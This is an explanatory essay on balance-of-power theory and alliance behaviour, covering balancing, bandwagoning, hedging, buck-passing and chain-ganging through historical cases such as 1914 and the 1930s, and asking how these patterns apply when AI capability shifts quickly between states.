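# Balancing, bandwagoning and alliances when AI power shifts quickly

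## What can a state do when another state pulls ahead?

The main claim of balance-of-power theory in international relations is that when one state grows much stronger than the rest, the others resist by arming or forming alliances. Scholars developed the theory mostly from the history of European wars since the sixteenth century and from the Cold War, when power meant soldiers, factories, population and, later, nuclear weapons. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer source of power, and governments now compete over it. A government whose rival pulls ahead in AI has roughly the same options that governments had when a neighbour raised a bigger army. Those options may not work as well, because AI capability can grow quickly and much of it is out of sight on companies' computers.

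### Why another state's power is a concern

The theory starts from anarchy, which in international relations means that no authority stands above states, not that there is disorder. A state that fears its neighbour has no police to call. *Grand Strategy* (McCallion, 2024), an explainer for a think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy, makes the usual argument that each state therefore has to provide for its own defence. No government can be sure what another intends, so none can rely on goodwill alone.

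A strong state can worry even states it has no quarrel with, because its intentions may change with its next government while its army remains. A weak state can lose its independence, as Poland did in the late eighteenth century when its neighbours divided it among themselves. It did not become a state again until the end of the First World War.

"Balance of power" commonly means either the distribution of power among states, equal or not, or a rough equilibrium in which no state can dominate the others.

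### The options and their names

A state balances when it acts to offset another state's power or threat. The most direct method is internal balancing, or building up its own capabilities. The Cold War arms race was largely internal balancing. The Soviet Union could field more troops in Europe, so the United States sought an advantage in technology, above all in nuclear weapons. McCallion notes that when the Soviet arsenal approached the American one in size in the 1970s, the United States spent more on research to stay ahead in quality. A state can balance internally without anyone else's consent, but it needs more wealth and industry than most states have.

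External balancing means allying with other states. Britain did this for centuries, backing one coalition after another against the strongest power in Europe: Habsburg Spain, then Bourbon and Napoleonic France, then Germany twice. It wanted to stop any single power from gathering enough resources on the Continent to defeat the Royal Navy and cross the Channel, and it sought no territory there itself. Such alliances can join governments that detest each other, as when Britain fought alongside the Soviet Union against Hitler.

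Soft balancing is a milder response, in which a state uses institutions, rules, diplomacy and economic measures, rather than arms or military alliances, to restrain a stronger one. Scholars took up the idea after the Cold War, when no alliance formed against the United States. *Soft Balancing against the United States* (Pape 2005) describes measures that delay, frustrate and undermine American policies without directly challenging American military superiority. T.V. Paul, in an article the same year, cited the 1999 Kosovo crisis as an example. Russia and China feared that a NATO war against Yugoslavia, on behalf of Kosovo's Albanians, would set a precedent for intervention in their own separatist regions. They kept the United Nations from approving the war, but NATO went ahead anyway. Paul expects states to choose soft balancing when the dominant state worries them without endangering their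 sovereignty, supplies economic or security benefits they cannot replace, and cannot easily retaliate.

A state can instead bandwagon, which means siding with the stronger or more threatening state for safety or gain. Scholars have disagreed about how broadly to define the term. Kenneth Waltz, whose version of balance-of-power theory is the best known, used it for joining the stronger coalition. Stephen Walt later proposed that states balance against the most threatening state, judged by its intentions and location as well as its strength, so he redefined bandwagoning as aligning with the source of danger. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, objected that this definition makes bandwagoning a kind of surrender and leaves out states that join a winner to share the winnings. Italy, for example, declared war on France in June 1940, when the German army had almost defeated the French.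 Mussolini wanted territory, and safety from Germany was not his main motive. Walt had listed the case as bandwagoning, though it fits his definition badly.

Many governments avoid choosing a side by hedging, which means keeping ties with rival powers so as not to depend wholly on either. The standard example is Southeast Asia since the 1990s. Singapore, for instance, hosts American warships, and its largest trading partner is China. Kuik (2025), in *The Feasibility and Future of Middle-state Hedging*, reports a growing consensus among scholars that "hedging" describes such policies better than "balancing" or "bandwagoning" does. In *Hedging as a Policy Without Pronouncement*, Kuik calls these countries "middle states" because they lie between competing powers, whatever their size. He argues that most of them have chosen neither to side with Washington against Beijing nor to defer to Beijing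 for profit or protection.

Buck-passing means leaving the burden of resisting a threat to another state. When Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, which the peace treaties forbade, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that it was time for Britain to take the lead in opposing Germany. Neither France nor Britain used force. A state may pass the buck to save money and lives, or because it hopes to end up stronger while other states exhaust each other.

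Chain-ganging is the opposite error to buck-passing. A state is drawn into a war because an ally whose survival it needs has entered it. Germany followed Austria-Hungary to war in 1914 because it had no other great power on its side on the Continent and could not let this one collapse. For the same reason, Germany could not restrain its ally by threatening to stay out. *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (Christensen and Snyder, 1990) treats both errors as failures of balancing among several great powers, in which states do too little when they pass the buck and too much when they chain-gang.

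### Waltz's argument and what it takes for granted

Waltz set out his version of the theory in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). In outline it runs as follows.

1. No authority above states protects them, so each must look after itself.
2. States want at least to survive. They may also want wealth or influence, but they can pursue these safely only once they are secure.
3. Power is never evenly spread, and from time to time one state or coalition becomes strong enough to endanger the others.
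4. The others then have reason to join the weaker side. A state that helps the strongest to win must afterwards live with a victor that nobody can restrain.
5. States that ignore this tend to suffer for it, and the rest learn from their example. Balances of power therefore form again and again, whether or not any government intends to create one.

Technology enters at the third step. Paul's restatement of the theory's premises lists innovation alongside unequal growth as a source of military and economic advantage. The fourth step is the most disputed because it depends on what states want. Waltz accepted that states that want to maximize their power would join the stronger side, but he thought most states care first about keeping their position. Schweller replies that this describes only states that are content with their position.

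Waltz meant his theory to explain a pattern across the whole system of states, not to predict what one government will do next year. Christensen and Snyder complain that the theory sometimes implies both a policy and its exact opposite. It is therefore little help in predicting whether Japan or Germany will balance against a particular rival at a particular time.

For the argument to work in practice, states must also be able to see the shift in power, and the shift must be slow enough for them to respond.

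For most of history, states could easily take the first condition for granted. Their estimates of power were always rough, but they rested on things that are hard to hide. The Correlates of War Project, an academic collection of data on war that McCallion cites, rates states by military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. A foreign ministry could follow most of these from abroad, and few of them double in a year. A large advance in AI might not change any of the six measures except energy consumption.

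The second condition for balancing to work is that other states' response arrives before the rising state can use its advantage. Paul expected American military dominance to last for some time even after China overtook the United States in gross economic terms, because most modern weapons take a long time to develop and deploy. This delay gives other states time to notice a rising power and arm against it, but it also slows their own arming.

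Waltz, in *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, granted that a theory no longer applies if the conditions it assumes have changed. He meant a deeper change than a new technology, such as an end to anarchy. A sudden or hidden advance in AI would not end anarchy, so states would have the same motive to balance as before, but they might lack the warning or the time to do so.

### What an AI lead consists of

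An AI leader is a state whose firms and agencies hold the most capable AI models at a given time, called frontier models, and the computing power to run them. Computing power, or compute, depends on specialized chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that feeds them. Developers need compute both to train a model and to run it, so a country with an excellent model but few chips can run only a limited number of copies. A state's lead also depends on the researchers and engineers who know how to build the models, and on how far its businesses, laboratories and armed forces have worked AI into what they do.

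A lead in AI can turn into economic power if AI lets a country produce more with the same workforce, and a richer country can pay for larger forces. It can also add to military power more quickly. AI can help to analyse intelligence, plan operations, guide weapons and break into computer networks, and for some of these tasks an armed force needs only access to a model and the compute to run it, not a new factory. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal mentions that the American military used Anthropic's model Claude to support its operations in Iran. He also raises the possibility that advanced models will speed up the development of their successors, in which case the gap between leaders and followers could widen by itself.

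A lead in AI does not automatically turn into economic or military power. Experts consulted for *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the research organisation RAND, expected the United States to keep making the breakthroughs but thought China might do better at putting existing AI into its workflows and weapons. If they were right, the country with the best models might not gain the most from them.

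American AI capability also belongs mainly to private companies. Segal compares about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. The government cannot assume that these firms will do what it wants. When Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk while its forces were still using Claude. In China, Segal argues, the Communist Party is clearly in command, and a policy of military-civil fusion moves technology from firms to the armed forces.

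How much a state that has fallen behind can do depends on which of the leader's advantages it can buy or copy and which the leader can withhold.

Governments and firms can buy chips or rent compute in someone else's data centre. The best chips are very hard to copy because only a handful of companies can make them, so the governments that oversee those companies can deny them to others. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has used access to chips as an instrument of policy since. Pavel and colleagues' 2023 claim that AI lacked obvious inputs for governments to control has therefore held up poorly.

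A state's access to a model depends largely on how the developer releases it. A company that offers a model only over the internet can cut off a customer, or a whole country, at any time. Segal thinks firms might do this to weaker states in a dispute over taxes or content rules. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download its trained parameters and run them on sufficient hardware, and the developer cannot take it back. Methods also spread through published research and engineers who change jobs.

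Skilled people move, but slowly and partly by their own choice. According to Segal, the United States attracts the most talented researchers, while China trains close to half of the world's top tier. Use is the one component that no supplier can fully provide. A country can buy a model for its hospitals or army, but it still has to reorganize them around it. This is also hopeful for a country without frontier models, because it can adopt AI widely without having invented it.

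### Who holds what at the end of 2026

American firms lead at the end of 2026, and the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. China is second. Its best models trail the American ones by some months, but its developers lead in open-weight models. The American lead in computing hardware is larger. By Segal's figures, the United States had about 75 percent of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025, and China had 15 percent. Every other country depends on one or both of them. That includes the middle powers, meaning economically advanced or regionally important states other than the United States and China, such as Japan, India, South Korea, the Gulf states and the larger members of the European Union. Many of them hope to become indispensable in some part of the supply chain or to achieve AI sovereignty, which means controlling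 their own AI systems. Segal doubts that AI sovereignty is within their reach if frontier models continue to require enormous amounts of energy, computing power and capital.

He calls this AI world bipolar, as Waltz called the Cold War. Waltz thought that two superpowers facing each other would have little cause for chain-ganging or buck-passing, since neither needs its allies to survive and no smaller state can take on the other superpower in its place. Each relies on internal balancing. The comparison only partly holds for AI. Most of the advanced chips in American data centres are made in Taiwan, in factories that depend on machines from the Netherlands, so the leader needs some of its smaller partners in a way that the United States did not in 1960.

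## Do states usually balance against the strongest power?

Waltz expected balances of power to form repeatedly, and scholars have since tested this idea on several historical periods. Over the past five centuries, Europe's great powers tended to combine against any state that came close to dominating the Continent. They seldom combined against the leading naval power, and outside Europe one state quite often came to rule the others. An AI leader such as the United States looks more like a naval power than like Napoleon's France, though the comparison is imperfect.

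### Land powers and sea powers

In some of the most systematic work on Europe, a 2005 article by Jack Levy and William Thompson examined whether the European great powers from 1495 to 1999 allied against the leading state when it held an unusually large share of military strength. *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (Levy and Thompson 2007) summarises the result. Great powers systematically balanced against land powers that approached hegemony, meaning dominance over all the rest, but not against leading land powers that were weaker than that. Being the strongest state in Europe was therefore not enough to provoke an opposing coalition.

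*Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson, 2010) compared this European record with the record at sea, measuring land power by the size of armies and sea power by the share of major warships. Coalitions against the leader were frequent in Europe and much rarer in the global maritime system. A bigger lead also had a different effect at sea. As one state's share of naval power rose, coalitions against it became fewer and smaller, and other states allied with it more often than against it.

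Levy and Thompson explain this by arguing that sea powers want access to markets more than the territory of other great powers. Sea powers are also less able to take that territory, since a navy can blockade a port or seize a colony but cannot march on an inland capital such as Vienna. In the decades after 1815, Britain had by far the largest fleet but a small army, so Austria had more to fear from France or Russia. Britain was also useful as an ally, and had paid much of the cost of the coalitions against Napoleon.

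Exceptions include 1672, when England and France together attacked the Dutch Republic, then the leading trader at sea, and the American War of Independence, when France, Spain and the Dutch all fought Britain. States can also resist a leading power without forming an alliance against it. In 1889 Britain adopted the rule that its navy should match the next two largest combined, which suggests it expected other states to build ships against it. A test that counts coalitions misses this kind of internal balancing. Since 1816, great powers have often preferred arming themselves and copying each other's military methods to relying on allies.

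Five centuries of history also provide few separate cases. Europe saw perhaps half a dozen serious bids for dominance. The world had only a handful of leading sea powers, and Britain held that position for about two centuries. With so few states, the peculiarities of one could explain much of the pattern. Levy and Thompson thought that both the European and the maritime patterns depended on a distinctive set of arrangements and probably would not hold in other systems.

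### Outside Europe

*Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) collects case studies by specialists on other state systems, where several independent states had dealt with one another for a long time, most of them before modern Europe existed. The cases include the Middle East under Assyria from 900 to 600 BCE, India from about 500 to 232 BCE, the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome, the states of ancient China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800 and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. Each contributor asked whether states tried to balance and whether one of them came to dominate anyway.

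Kaufman and colleagues found no general tendency toward balance. Domination by one state was common. Assyria conquered most of the Middle East, Rome the whole Mediterranean, and the Maurya dynasty most of India. In East Asia, China was the leading state for most of six centuries without its neighbours combining against it.

Explanations for failed balancing are mostly familiar. Each threatened state left the fighting to the others, or they could not agree on which neighbour was the real danger. Some could not copy the strongest power's methods because the necessary reforms would have hurt the people who ran the state. The outcome also depended on whether a conqueror could tax and conscript its new subjects. If it could, it grew stronger with each conquest; otherwise it was soon overstretched.

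Balancing failed to stop the state of Qin in ancient China. In the fourth century BCE, Qin introduced mass conscription, direct taxation and promotion for success in battle. Its rivals formed coalitions against it more than once, but Qin broke them up by offering separate deals to individual members and bribing their officials. Between 230 and 221 BCE, it conquered the six remaining states.

One may fairly object that these states had poor information and slow communications, and that an Assyrian or Chinese kingdom is a poor guide to what Japan or France would do now. But this objection also limits the theory, because if balances form only under particular conditions, one has to show that those conditions are present. In *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a review of four books on the subject, the political scientist Daniel Nexon concludes that the evidence in them rules out the stronger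 versions of the theory. He thinks a weak version might still be defensible if it kept Waltz's account of the pressures on states but dropped his prediction about where those pressures lead.

### Counting the decisions of smaller states

*The Origins of Alliances* (Walt, 1987) asks the narrower question of what a government does when another state threatens it. Walt identified 36 alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979 and broke them down into 86 decisions by individual governments. Governments balanced against the main threat far more often than they bandwagoned with it. Bandwagoning occurred mainly among states that were weak or had no useful allies.

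The governments in his study could change sides quickly, and Slantchev's (2001) review of the book describes an example. In 1955 Iraq sought Arab leadership through the Baghdad Pact, a Western-backed alliance. Syria and Saudi Arabia feared the pact and sided with Egypt under Gamal Abdel Nasser. Nasser won, which made Egypt a greater threat to its neighbours than Iraq was. In 1957 Saudi Arabia and Jordan left him and sided with Iraq.

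Walt found that regional powers were largely indifferent to the global balance between Washington and Moscow. The Saudis and Jordanians, for example, worried about Cairo and Baghdad. His data therefore support the claim that states balance against nearby threats, but offer little support for the claim that they balance against the world's strongest power. During the Cold War, states tended instead to side with the strongest power, the United States. Stuenkel (2013), in another review of the book, notes that the American alliances contained about three times as many people as the Soviet ones. Walt attributes this to the Soviet Union seeming more threatening.

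Whether a case counts as balancing or bandwagoning is open to dispute. In the 1970s Egypt abandoned the Soviet Union for the United States, the main supplier of its enemy Israel. Steven David, one of the critics whose work Schweller reviews, calls this "omnibalancing" rather than bandwagoning, meaning that a ruler appeases a secondary enemy to resist a more dangerous one, who may be a rival at home. Apart from his own point about bandwagoning for gain, Schweller thinks Walt's theory survives most such criticism. Others doubt that threats were the main reason Arab governments held together. Records of conflict and cooperation in the region show more unity against Israel, at least into the 1970s, than Walt's account implies, and Arab nationalism may explain that unity better than threats do.

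Counting how many states took each side can also mislead. Fiammenghi, in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*, points out that many states joined Napoleon, including Denmark and Saxony, and that Austria fought him almost alone in 1809. A count would show bandwagoning, but France still lost because a few large states were willing to bear the burden of opposing it. Fiammenghi argues that scholars should look at whether the leading state became more or less secure, regardless of what most states did.

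Counting the governments that oppose the strongest power is a poor way to measure balancing in AI. Such a count would give the Netherlands, which builds machines used to make chips, the same weight as Portugal. It would also overlook that if China keeps up with the United States by its own efforts, the two are roughly balanced even if every other country buys American AI.

### The missing coalition after 1991

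The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991 and left the United States without an equal. By the mid-2000s the United States accounted for nearly half of the world's military spending. No group of great powers has formed a military alliance against it since 1991, although on a simple reading of Waltz, other major powers should have begun to combine. NATO lost its original enemy but grew from 16 members to 26 by 2004. Russia and China signed a friendship treaty in 2001, but it did not commit either country to fight for the other.

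Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, in *World Out of Balance* (2008), argue that the American lead was too large for balancing to work. In their view, balance-of-power theory applies to a state that is still rising toward dominance, when others can hope to stop it. After 1991 the United States was already dominant, leading in wealth, military strength and technology. A coalition able to match it would have needed most of the other major powers, each of which would have preferred to leave the effort to the others. Geography made this harder, because a Chinese build-up large enough to worry Washington would first have alarmed Japan and India, which would have turned to the United States for help.

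Fiammenghi turns this argument into a curve relating a state's power, meaning its capabilities relative to those of others, to its security, meaning its probability of survival. At first, security rises with power because a stronger state deters enemies and attracts allies. Past a certain point, which he calls the security threshold, more power makes the state less safe. Its allies begin to fear its control over them more than they fear the common enemy, some of them leave, and neutral states start to take sides. If the state keeps growing despite this, it may reach an "absolute" threshold at which no coalition could defeat it. Opposition is then pointless, so the others bandwagon and its security rises again. His examples are Macedonia and Rome.

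The curve reconciles the European record with the ancient ones, since Napoleon would have passed the first threshold and Rome both. But it gives no figure for either threshold, so the main sign that a state has crossed the absolute threshold is that other states no longer balance against it. Fiammenghi recognizes a similar problem in realism as a whole. If one realist theory predicts balancing and another predicts lasting dominance, some version of realism will be right whatever happens.

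There are at least four other explanations for the missing coalition.

- **Distance.** Two oceans separate the United States from the other great powers, and it had no land border with any state that might have led a coalition. For Levy and Thompson there was no puzzle to solve, because the United States was the leading sea power and states do not usually ally against those. American troops were stationed in Europe and East Asia, however, so distance alone cannot be the answer. They were mostly there because the host governments wanted them.
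- **Restraint.** On Walt's theory, the United States was the most powerful state without being the most threatening, since it showed little interest in annexing anybody. The invasion of Iraq in 2003 tested this. France, Germany and Russia opposed it through diplomacy, which Pape and Paul count as soft balancing, but none of them had reason to think it would be next.
- **Shared interests.** Many states gained from American protection and from access to American markets. Fiammenghi considers the possibility that a dominant state can sidestep balancing by providing benefits to would-be opponents.
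- **Too little time.** Waltz (2000) held that a new balance would form, and that his theory could not predict when. He named China, Japan and a more united Europe among the candidates to restore the balance.

China's conduct since then gives Waltz some support. It has increased its military spending for about three decades and now has more warships than the United States. Brooks and Wohlforth can reply that they would expect this buildup as the American lead shrank. Neither argument accounts well for Germany and Japan, which had the wealth and technology to become independent military powers in the 1990s but chose to stay under American protection. Their distance from the United States and the interests they shared with it explain that choice better. The size of the lead probably mattered most for Russia and China in the first decade, when they had the motive to resist but lacked the means.

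The disagreement still divides American foreign policy. Defense Priorities, a think tank, describes the two camps as primacists, who consider American dominance stable, and restrainers, who expect that pursuing dominance will exhaust the country and provoke the balancing it was meant to prevent.

### Is an AI leader more like a sea power?

The United States' position in AI arguably resembles that of the Dutch and British as trading powers. An American AI company earns money from customers abroad, much as their merchants did, and neither the company nor its government needs to occupy a country to sell to it. Other states benefit from what the leader sells, and for most of them a neighbour's army remains a more pressing danger than American AI. If the comparison holds, a growing American lead should attract more partners and provoke few opposing alliances.

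Part of the resemblance, though, arises because the present AI leader is also the leading sea power. In *By Land or by Sea*, Paine (2025) interprets today's great-power competition as one between maritime and continental powers. China has land borders with fourteen countries and a territorial dispute with India, one of the largest of them. If China took the lead in AI, its neighbours would have the same reasons for alarm that France's neighbours had in 1700, and the record of leading sea powers would be a poor guide to how those neighbours would behave.

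AI also lacks the limits that made a navy tolerable. Austria could tolerate British naval supremacy because ships could not reach Vienna. AI can improve the performance of armies as well as fleets, and an intrusion into a computer network can reach a landlocked capital as easily as a port. Navies were also more dangerous than the shortage of coalitions against them suggests. Gartzke and Lindsay (2020) found that naval power is associated with a higher risk of starting disputes, because it lets leaders intervene in distant places where they have less at stake. An AI lead that made intervention easier might have a similar effect.

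Brooks and Wohlforth's argument is harder to apply to AI than it may seem. In the 1990s the United States led in nearly everything, but its lead in AI is narrower, and China has the larger manufacturing industry and a modern military. An AI lead could make balancing impossible only if it first produced a decisive advantage in wealth or weapons. Fiammenghi's curve is also of limited use here because he assumes that internal balancing, which is China's main response, is relatively ineffective. The curve has no time axis either, although he does say that balancing fails if a state rises too fast for the others to organise.

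None of these tests includes a leading state whose advantage rested on a technology it could rent to other states and then switch off. Britain could close a sea lane to an enemy, but it could not disable ships it had already sold. The nearest precedent may be the Global Positioning System (GPS), the American satellite navigation network. The United States lets the whole world use it for free, and until 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate than the military one. No states formed an alliance in response, but Russia kept its own satellite system, and the European Union and China built theirs. All three continued to use GPS in the meantime, and China's system did not reach global coverage until 2020.

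Counting alliances would have missed all of that, and it would work no better for AI. A government might rent American computing power for its hospitals, run a Chinese open-weight model in its ministries and pay a domestic company to develop another model. A researcher could classify that government as a bandwagoner, a hedger or a balancer, depending on which of these arrangements they looked at.

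Renting AI also makes a state's strength harder to measure. Running logistics and intelligence analysis on a foreign model makes a country more capable, and estimates of its power would normally count that added capability. But the country could lose the model overnight in a quarrel with the supplier. A coalition of countries that rent from the AI leader would be weaker against the leader than against anyone else, so balancing could become hopeless sooner than one would expect from their combined capabilities.

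## Why did balancing fail before the two world wars?

Germany threatened to dominate Europe twice in the twentieth century, and both times a coalition eventually defeated it, but without preventing the war or keeping it small. In 1914 the great powers' alliances turned a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia into a continental war within about a week. In the 1930s much the same powers failed to combine in time, and Hitler took his neighbours one by one. Waltz blamed both the chain-ganging of 1914 and the buck-passing of the 1930s on the existence of several great powers, but a cause present in both periods cannot explain why governments made opposite mistakes.

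### Belief in attack and belief in defence

Christensen and Snyder start from Waltz's view that when several great powers are about equally strong, none is safe alone, so each has a stake in its allies' survival. They argue that how urgently a power must help its allies also depends on whether the weapons and geography of the time make it easier to conquer territory or to hold it. They take this factor, the balance between offence and defence, from the political scientist Robert Jervis.

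Leaders who believe that attackers have the advantage expect wars to be short. They fear that an ally left to fight alone will collapse before help arrives, leaving them to face the winner by themselves. They therefore promise support in advance, with few conditions, and plan to fight at full strength from the first day. Because the ally knows that they can't risk staying out, they have little power to restrain it.

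If leaders believe that defenders have the advantage, they expect an ally to hold out for months or years without them. They also expect that even a victorious aggressor would come out of the war exhausted, while a state that stood aside would still have its whole army. Each government is therefore tempted to let another fight first.

The argument concerns whether leaders believed attack or defence had the advantage, and in both periods they were badly wrong. In 1914 machine guns, trenches and railways favoured the defender, yet most general staffs planned to attack. By the late 1930s tanks and aircraft had made rapid conquest much easier, yet most governments expected another stalemate. Christensen and Snyder offer two explanations for these mistakes. Leaders drew on the last big war they remembered, and European wars before 1914 had often been short. Armies also tend to prefer attacking,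 and civilians controlled them less closely in 1914 than in the 1930s. In *The Cult of the Offensive*, Van Evera (1984) describes how this preference spread from soldiers to civilian leaders and the public, and considers it a principal cause of the First World War.

The argument applies most directly to geography like Europe's, where a state's neighbour is often its enemy and the country beyond that neighbour is a natural ally. France and Russia could threaten Germany from both sides, but neither could easily send troops to the other.

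### July 1914, alliance by alliance

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb nationalist shot the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo. Several leaders in Vienna saw a chance to crush Serbia, but first wanted to know what Germany would do. 1914-1918-Online's *July Crisis 1914* recounts how an Austrian envoy went to Berlin on 5 July and obtained the "blank cheque", Kaiser Wilhelm II's promise of German support even if the result was war with Russia. German leaders feared that Russia's growing army and railways would soon make it unbeatable, and preferred to fight early if they had to fight at all. On 7 July ministers in Vienna agreed, with only the Hungarian prime minister objecting, to send Serbia an ultimatum that it would almost certainly refuse.

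Christensen and Snyder connect Germany's promise to its war plan. The elder Moltke, an earlier chief of staff, had wanted to defend in the west and make a limited attack on Russia, which might have kept France out. Alfred von Schlieffen, a later chief of staff, thought the French would break through those defences, so Germany would have to defeat France first. His plan left few German troops facing Russia at the start of a war and made Germany more dependent on the Austro-Hungarian army. It also meant that a war with Russia over the Balkans would begin with a German invasion of France.

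In 1909 France had given Russia only tepid support in a dispute over Bosnia, and in 1911 Russia did the same for France over Morocco. French leaders then concluded that war with Germany was almost inevitable and that losing Russia as an ally was a greater danger than a Balkan quarrel. When Austria-Hungary mobilised part of its army in late 1912, Raymond Poincaré assured the Russian ambassador that France would go to war if Russia did. His war minister rebuked the Russian military attaché because Russia was doing too little. Russia was short of supplies and more cautious than France.

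Russia's change of mind is the best evidence for the theory. In 1910 its General Staff expected Germany to strike east first in a war over the Balkans, but resisted a tighter commitment to France. Soon afterwards it expected Germany to strike France first, and Russia tightened its commitment because its planners feared that France would fall within weeks and make a separate peace. A state that balances only when it is next in line would have relaxed instead. In August 1914 Russia invaded East Prussia before it had finished mobilising. Germany moved two army corps from the west to meet the attack, and destroyed a Russian army of about 100,000 men at Tannenberg.

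The link between Russia and Serbia fits the argument least well. Russia saw itself as the protector of the Slavs, and it began military preparations on 24 July, the day after Serbia received Austria's ultimatum. But Serbia was small, and its defeat would not have left Russia defenceless. Concern for prestige and fear that Austria would dominate the Balkans explain Russia's conduct better than any need for the Serbian army.

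Britain felt safer behind its defences than its partners did, and it made the most conditional commitment. It had the Channel, the strongest fleet and an empire to draw on, so a French defeat would have threatened it less quickly. David Lloyd George, then chancellor of the exchequer, predicted in 1912 that a German offensive would bog down. Britain looked for a settlement until the last days of the 1914 crisis and at first planned to send only about four divisions to France. It limited its contribution until 1916, when France was close to exhaustion and Russia seemed likely to drop out.

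### Britain, France and the Soviet Union against Hitler

Hitler came to power in 1933, rearmed Germany and sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936. In 1938 he annexed Austria and demanded the border regions of Czechoslovakia, which Britain and France gave him at Munich. Czechoslovakia had 34 good divisions, strong fortifications and one of Europe's largest arms industries. Hitler occupied most of the rest of the country in March 1939. Each success added to German strength, and by 1941 about 40 percent of Germany's steel came from outside its 1937 borders.

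France passed up a good opportunity to fight Germany in 1938 and went to war in worse conditions a year later. An attack on Czechoslovakia would have left Germany with only eight divisions in the west, where the French would have outnumbered them about seven to one. Germany's western fortifications then had 517 bunkers, some so new that the concrete had not set. By September 1939 Germany had 11,283 bunkers and 35 divisions there. The difference for France was British support. Britain had offered no help in a war over Czechoslovakia, but in 1939 it guaranteed Poland's independence and began to enlarge its army. French leaders thought they would lose a long war alone and could win a defensive one with British help. They did not extend the Maginot Line, their chain of frontier forts, to cover the route through Belgium, partly so that Britain would have to help defend that route.

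**Britain** again wanted to contribute as little as it safely could, a policy it called limited liability. Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister, thought French defences were so strong that Hitler might never attack them, and he expected a blockade to wear Germany down. His war minister argued for announcing that no British army would cross the Channel, since France would then have to extend the Maginot Line to the sea at its own expense. Most officials thought this too risky. They feared that France would give up without some British troops, and that Germany might then bomb Britain from Belgium and the Netherlands.

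Confidence in French defences had encouraged Britain to hold back, but growing confidence in its own air defences made it more willing to oppose Germany. At Munich, Chamberlain gave in partly because he overestimated German bombers. He then moved spending from bombers to fighters, and by mid-1939 he believed that an air attack on Britain would probably fail. This made it easier for him to guarantee Poland.

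**The Soviet Union** passed the buck most completely. As early as 1925, Stalin said that if war came, his country should enter it last. In 1938 he offered to help Czechoslovakia if France did too, but the Soviet Union bordered neither Czechoslovakia nor Germany, so the French would have done most of the fighting. In March 1939 he said that Britain and France were stronger than Germany and could resist it by themselves. One of his generals had returned from the Spanish Civil War convinced that massed tanks could not achieve a quick breakthrough. That August Stalin signed a non-aggression pact with Hitler. He was astonished when France collapsed in 1940. According to Khrushchev's memoirs, he asked his colleagues, "Couldn't they put up any resistance at all?" Germany invaded the Soviet Union a year later.

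Christensen and Snyder think that if Stalin had known France could fall in about a month, he would probably have attacked Germany while it was invading France, as the tsar's army did in 1914. No one can test this, and Stalin had a large part of his officer corps shot or imprisoned in 1937 and 1938, which gave him another reason to delay. But ideology is a weak alternative explanation for the missing alliance, because republican France had allied with an autocratic tsar.

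The French case fits this explanation less well. The army chief, Maurice Gamelin, told French politicians in 1938 that an attack on the German fortifications would be slow and bloody, but he told Chamberlain that a joint attack would surely succeed. Christensen and Snyder acknowledge that French leaders adjusted their estimates to suit a policy they already favoured. In Britain, the military writer Basil Liddell Hart likewise opposed sending a large army to the Continent before he had worked out why tanks would favour the defender. If governments choose their beliefs about warfare to justify passing the buck, those beliefs cannot be the main cause of it. Christensen and Snyder reply that leaders still had to make their policy look plausible, and that the French really did believe they could hold out with British help. This reply supports part of the argument, but it doesn't explain why France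 and Britain wanted to pass the buck in the first place.

### Did the alliances cause the war of 1914?

Tierney (2011) argues in *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?* that the logic of chain-ganging is flawed and that the theory does not fit its standard example, the First World War. In a passage quoted in an E-International Relations student essay, he describes the theory as a story about a hawk and a dove. The dove wants peace but cannot survive without the hawk. The hawk knows this and behaves recklessly, and the dove reluctantly follows it into war.

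In early July 1914, Germany's leaders urged Austria-Hungary to act quickly. Vienna had asked for their support before it planned the ultimatum, so a German refusal might well have prevented it. Allies had restrained one another before. In 1912, for example, the Russians believed that Germany was holding Austria-Hungary back. Otte (2014), in *July Crisis*, also concludes that the alliance system was not decisive for much of the crisis and puts more weight on the failings and miscalculations of the people in charge.

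The events of late July 1914 fit the theory better. Mulligan (2015) writes in *Germany's Blank Cheque to Austria-Hungary* that German leaders had expected a rapid Austrian strike and doubted that Russia was ready to fight. When a general war became probable, the Kaiser and his chancellor tried and failed to amend their promise of support.

In *Multipolarity, Perceptions, and the Tragedy of 1914* (2011), Christensen and Snyder replied to Tierney that they had only tried to explain why a war in Europe spread across the whole continent, not why wars start. That fits most of their evidence, which concerns war plans and promises of help. But their 1990 article sometimes claimed more, such as when it called the war largely the result of a spiral in which alliances magnified local disputes. The narrower claim is safer. Austria-Hungary and Germany chose to risk a war, and the alliances and offensive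 plans help explain why so many other countries were in it by 4 August.

Keir Lieber's *The New History of World War I* (2007) uses newly available evidence to argue that German leaders expected a long and bloody war, had no blueprint for a quick victory and provoked the war to dominate Europe. If he is right, Germany is a poor example of a state misled by faith in the offensive. The French and Russian cases would still hold, since they rest on those countries' own fears that the war in the west would be decided quickly.

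### Governments that saw the danger and did too little

Christensen and Snyder treat each government as making a strategic calculation, even if a bad one. Schweller, in *Unanswered Threats* (2004), instead looks for causes inside the state. He calls the problem underbalancing, which occurs when a state fails to resist a dangerous aggressor, or resists inefficiently, even though concessions will not satisfy the aggressor and the state's efforts are essential to stopping it.

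In his account, four things decide whether a state balances. Its willingness to balance depends on whether its leaders agree that there is a threat and what to do about it, and whether they are united enough to act together. Its ability to raise money and soldiers depends on whether society holds together and whether the government is secure in office.

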